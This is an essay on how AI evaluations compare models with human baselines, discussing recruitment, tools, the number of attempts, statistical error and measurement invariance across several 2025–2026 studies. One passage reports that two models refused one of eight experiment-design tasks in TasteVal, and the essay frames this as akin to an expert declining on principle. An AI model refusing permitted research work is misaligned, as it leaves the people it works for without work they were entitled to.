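Researchers often leave out details about the people they tested. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which some models had outscored people. It was hard to find out how many people had taken the tests, how the researchers had recruited them or how much their scores varied. Another study tested only one person before claiming that an image classifier had exceeded human performance.

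Cowley and colleagues proposed three principles, building on Firestone's advice to put similar limits on people and machines. The first is to think about how the two differ before designing the test. For example, a program that looks for pedestrians never gets tired, but a driver can use what she knows about the world to guess where pedestrians are likely to appear. The second is to give both sides the same questions, or at least questions of the same kind and difficulty. The third is to follow normal practice in psychology, which includes running a small pilot study, checking that participants are paying attention and reporting how much they differ from each other.

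Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) found in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that the problems persisted three years later. They drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, then reviewed 115 baselines against it. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably, although developers often claim "super-human" performance.

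*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists some of the problems that Wei and colleagues documented. Researchers tested very few people, or whoever was convenient. They gave people and models different sets of questions and didn't report how uncertain the results were. The paper adds that researchers often use graduate students or their own collaborators, who are easy to recruit but not representative of humanity.

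One remedy is to require better reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for developers who report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who use a human baseline should describe the people and how they recruited them, give statistics on their performance, explain how the human test differed from the machine's, and say how they got people to show what they could do. Developers without a baseline should explain why and offer some other comparison. A baseline can meet this standard and still be bad, but readers will be able to see what is wrong with it.

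### Google DeepMind's framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The framework covers what a system can do, not how it does it.

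Researchers would first test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks would be private, to prevent contamination, and would come in several formats, because an odd format can raise or lower anyone's score. An independent group would check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks, with the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. The researchers would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This gives a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of one overall score.

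The plan avoids most of the faults that Wei and colleagues found, but it is still only a plan. Burnell and colleagues say good tests are particularly scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Three of the plan's choices also deserve a closer look.

The first is how to read a profile. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". But about half of all people are below the median on any given faculty, so at least half the sample has significant weaknesses by this standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, the proportion of people above the median on all of them would be only

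(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

The true proportion would be larger, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it would probably still be a minority. Above-median scores on all ten may be a sensible target for a very general system, but they are not the level of a typical person. Researchers could make this clear by reporting how many people in the sample reach that target.

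The second choice is to include only adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States. Burnell and colleagues reason that real-world work requires knowledge and abilities that usually develop fully in adulthood and improve with schooling. This cut-off can change the result. Suppose 20 out of 100 adults did not finish secondary school, and a model outperforms all 20 of them and 30 of the other 80. The model outperforms 50% of all the adults, but only 37.5% of those in the baseline.

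Limiting the human comparison group to high-school graduates is reasonable when a test involves a lot of reading, since someone who struggles with written instructions might fail a test of attention for that reason alone. But a person who left school at 14 can obviously plan, remember and understand other people. If a model plans as well as she does, doing worse than high-school graduates doesn't show that it can't plan. The cut-off is therefore more suitable for studying whether a system could do skilled work than for studying whether it has a capacity at all. Researchers could test people with and without a high-school education and report the results separately.

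### Whose tools count?

The third choice is to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, rather than the bare model. Burnell and colleagues give practical reasons: companies often don't disclose how their products work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and users would learn little about the product they will use from a test of the bare model. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too, and nobody tries to test people without them.

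They admit that this is awkward, because a model would seem to become more intelligent when somebody connected it to better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. Burnell and colleagues say that people should at least have the same tools as the machine, but that wouldn't fix the quiz, which would then test how well both can search.

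It helps to decide first which capacity to test. Neither the people nor the machines should be able to search during a test of memory, but both should be able to if the test is whether they can find out when a treaty was signed. If the researchers can't switch off a product's search tool, they can still test the product, but they shouldn't call the result a memory score.

Giving both sides the same tools is hardest when the tool is a language model. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI systems can build other AI agents. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible limit of four hours, and could use an AI coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The AI system they competed against ran on the same model and did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. This suggests that a person can add something to the model's work, but we can't tell from it how well people would have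 done without the assistant.

### Instructions, attempts and effort

Lampinen's work on nested sentences showed that the result of a comparison can depend on who received instructions and practice. *GAIN* (2026), a test of what models do when a rule gets in the way of a goal, gave people the same instructions as the models. Seven people judged each of 1,200 scenarios. The only difference was that people clicked a button to answer, while models had to write their answers in a structured computer format. This difference is harmless as long as nobody counts a formatting mistake as a bad decision.

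Matching the test conditions for people and models is harder when people take a test twice. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts predicted the results of experiments in their own fields, then answered the same questions again after reading background material. The researchers chose this procedure to mirror how they had tested the models. But people remember the questions and may keep thinking about them between rounds, while a model that starts a new conversation has no memory of the first round. Some of any improvement in the experts' predictions could therefore come from extra thinking time. Giving the background material to a separate group of experts would avoid this problem.

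The number of attempts can reverse a verdict. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and a person solves it 60% of the time. If the model has five attempts and the researchers count any success, it scores about 83% and appears to beat a person who had only one attempt. With five attempts, the person would score about 99%. Allowing several attempts makes sense when it is easy to tell which one worked, as it often is with computer code. It makes less sense for a medical diagnosis, because a patient can't try five and keep the best.

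Human participants also have to take the test seriously. *GAIN* mixed in dummy scenarios that told participants which answer to choose, which exposed anyone who wasn't reading. A bored participant who clicks at random lowers the human average, but her score is very weak evidence of what people can do.

### An experiment with experts

Two studies from 2026 show how much these decisions matter. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well models and 24 experts designed AI experiments. Its eight tasks included choosing training data for a language model. The person or model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The agent wasn't told whether it was working for a person or a model.

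Both sides had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip, within a total of 120 hours. The experts also had 4 to 16 paid hours to read about their field beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it reached the same score as the experts in less than half their computing time. The final results were much closer, as Opus 5.5 improved on a simple starting solution only 14% more than the experts did. A reader could call this a large victory or a small one, depending on whether she cares more about speed or the finished work.

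Jaffe and Sherburn set a demanding human baseline. For each task, they compared a model's average result over six runs with the best result from a group of experts, which had three members on average. If the experts' results followed a bell curve, the best of three would typically be about 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert, so a model that only equalled the baseline would already be better than a typical expert in the study. The best of three results also depends on luck. Burnell and colleagues preferred the 99th percentile to the highest score in their sample because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

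Even with computing time matched, a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and a run by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary. For the price of one expert run, a laboratory could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result. Comparing them at equal cost would be right for a laboratory deciding how to spend its budget, but equal computing time is more useful for finding out who designs better experiments.

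The experts may have had some trouble with the unfamiliar set-up. A monitoring program rejected proposals that were too vague, about 5.6 per run from the experts and 0.5 from Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten, which suggests they were learning how to write proposals. Rejected proposals used none of their computing time, so the rejections probably didn't affect the result much, but a practice session would have removed the doubt.

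Two models, including Opus 5.5, refused to do one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data rather than failure, and the result hardly changed when they scored all participants on the other seven. This is consistent with how we treat people, since an expert who declines a task on principle hasn't shown that she can't do it.

In a further experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, because real research rarely comes with a clear score. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This drop doesn't show that people are better at messy problems, because the experts did the tasks only with the scoring rule visible, which is easier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore treat 0.54 as a lower bound.

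### An experiment with students and engineers

In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) made nearly the opposite choices. They tested what they call awareness, which covers knowledge of one's own thinking, oneself, other people and one's situation. They compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 with 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers.

| | *TasteVal* | *AwarenessBench* |
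|---|---|---|
| Human score | Best expert on each task | Average of each group |
| Machine score | Average of each model's runs | Best, median and worst of 18 models |
| Help for people | Internet, but no AI help with experiments | Calculator and dictionary, but no search engine or AI |
| Pay | About $119 an hour | $70 for up to five hours |

The best model scored 66.8 out of 100. The engineers averaged 66.7, the PhD students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7, while the median model scored 57.9. Li and colleagues report that the best model surpassed the human averages, but its lead over the engineers was only 0.1 points. They had 14,381 questions, which would have exhausted anyone, so they gave people just 153, with as few as ten for some abilities. The standard error shows how much a score on n questions is likely to vary by chance:

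standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model gets 60% of ten questions right, the standard error of its score is about 15 percentage points. Averaging over many abilities reduces the error, but a lead of 0.1 points is still too small to show a real difference.

Comparing the best of 18 models with the average of 12 people also favours the machines. This is reasonable if the question is whether any current model can do as well as an average engineer. To compare the best of both, Li and colleagues would have had to report the best person's result as well.

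Some of Li and colleagues' other choices favoured people. From their questions about theory of mind and implied meaning, they removed every question that three particular models had all answered correctly. Suppose a model and a person each get 80 out of 100 questions right, and the researchers remove 50 that the model got right. The model now has 30 out of 50, or 60%. If the person's mistakes are spread evenly over the questions, she still has 80%. The effect would be weaker for models not used in the filtering, but models often find the same questions easy. The researchers wanted to keep the test difficult, which is sensible for ranking models. For a fair comparison with people, they could have also removed questions that people found easy.

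The largest human advantage was in self-awareness, where even the lowest-scoring group beat the median model by 50.6%. Li and colleagues had four self-awareness tasks for models, but two of them made no sense for people. On a third, recognising one's own writing, all three people in a pilot study got everything right, so the researchers left it out of the human test and gave people a fixed score of 100% for it. The only self-awareness task that the 36 participants took was a set of 15 questions about the limits of their own knowledge. If the two tasks counted equally, a group that scored 60% on those questions would have received 80% for self-awareness. People may well be better at this than the models were, but much of the measured gap comes from the fixed score.

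### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

Matching the conditions may not be enough. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out that psychologists calibrate their tests on human populations. It argues that a machine's score on such a test is not strong evidence that the machine has the trait it measures in people.

A test given to both people and machines may lack measurement invariance. A test has this property if people or systems with the same amount of a trait tend to get the same score, whichever group they belong to. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to reason well, so a psychologist can learn something about a person's reasoning from a vocabulary test. But a program that looks words up in a dictionary would get full marks without being able to reason at all.

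Personality questionnaires show the problem. They often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) cites research in which people's scores on ordinary and reversed statements correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. In language models the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Habits of answering, such as a tendency to agree, accounted for 9–16% of the variation in people's responses and 81–90% in the models'. A model's score on such a questionnaire therefore mainly reflects its answering habits.

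The usual checks can miss this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes studies in which models' answers looked consistent by a standard statistical measure but did not group into the five personality traits that psychologists find in people. *AwarenessBench* has a similar weakness. In one of its tasks, models rate themselves on 18 statements from a human questionnaire about metacognition, and Li and colleagues treat high ratings as a sign of ability. A model that answered "almost always" every time would appear to have very strong metacognition.

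The evidence is less clear for tests of ability. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models a range of cognitive tasks and examined which scores were correlated. Scores on working-memory tasks had a correlation of only 0.08 in the models, compared with 0.32 in people. But the overall difference between models and people in the correlations between related tasks could have been due to chance.

The same objection applies to comparisons between people. *GYROval* reports that a well-known survey index of values doesn't measure the same thing in every country, and that researchers disagree about how strictly to require that it does. Few would give up comparing people from different countries for this reason, and it makes more sense to check each test before using it on a new group, whether Brazilians, teenagers or language models.

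The objection matters little if we only want to know whether a model can multiply. Inferring some wider ability from the test is riskier. A person who passes a written exam in medicine can nearly always tell whether the patient in front of her is awake, so examiners don't need to test for it. A language model might pass the same exam without being able to do that.

Tests designed for people can also miss weaknesses that people don't have. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, cite McCoy and colleagues' discovery that models do worse when the right answer is improbable text. Nobody designing a test for people would have thought to vary how probable the text of the answer was. Ibrahim and Cheng recommend using tests designed for machines alongside human ones. Researchers can then give the new tests to people too, as Fascendini and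 colleagues did with their altered riddles, to find out whether only machines have the weakness.

### Should people and machines compete at all?

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to testing machines against people. AI researchers usually consider a problem solved when a machine working alone beats people working alone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this standard encourages developers to build machines that replace workers, which could lower wages and leave people with less power. They would rather measure how much better a person can do with a machine's help.

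They also think that solo tests overlook useful abilities, such as asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping a colleague learn. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making a system more accurate could make a human-AI team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong. In another study, people and AI together judged the quality of medical evidence with 89–96% accuracy, better than either did alone. But a further study found that adding an AI teammate often harmed coordination and trust.

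Testing people and machines together is slow and expensive, and people differ so much that the results can be hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose that developers start with cheap tests of the machine alone, then try it with simulated users, and finally test it with real people before releasing it. The researchers would use simulated users only for early screening, because they accept that simulated users probably won't get tired or make biased judgements as real ones do.

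This is a strong argument about what developers should aim for, and a hospital choosing software for its doctors should want to know how well they do with it. But testing the team doesn't replace comparing people with machines, because researchers can't tell from a team's score which member had the ability. If a doctor and a model together make a diagnosis that neither usually makes alone, the model may have suggested the disease and the doctor ruled out the alternatives, or the other way round. To find out, researchers would still have to test each separately, under conditions fair to both.
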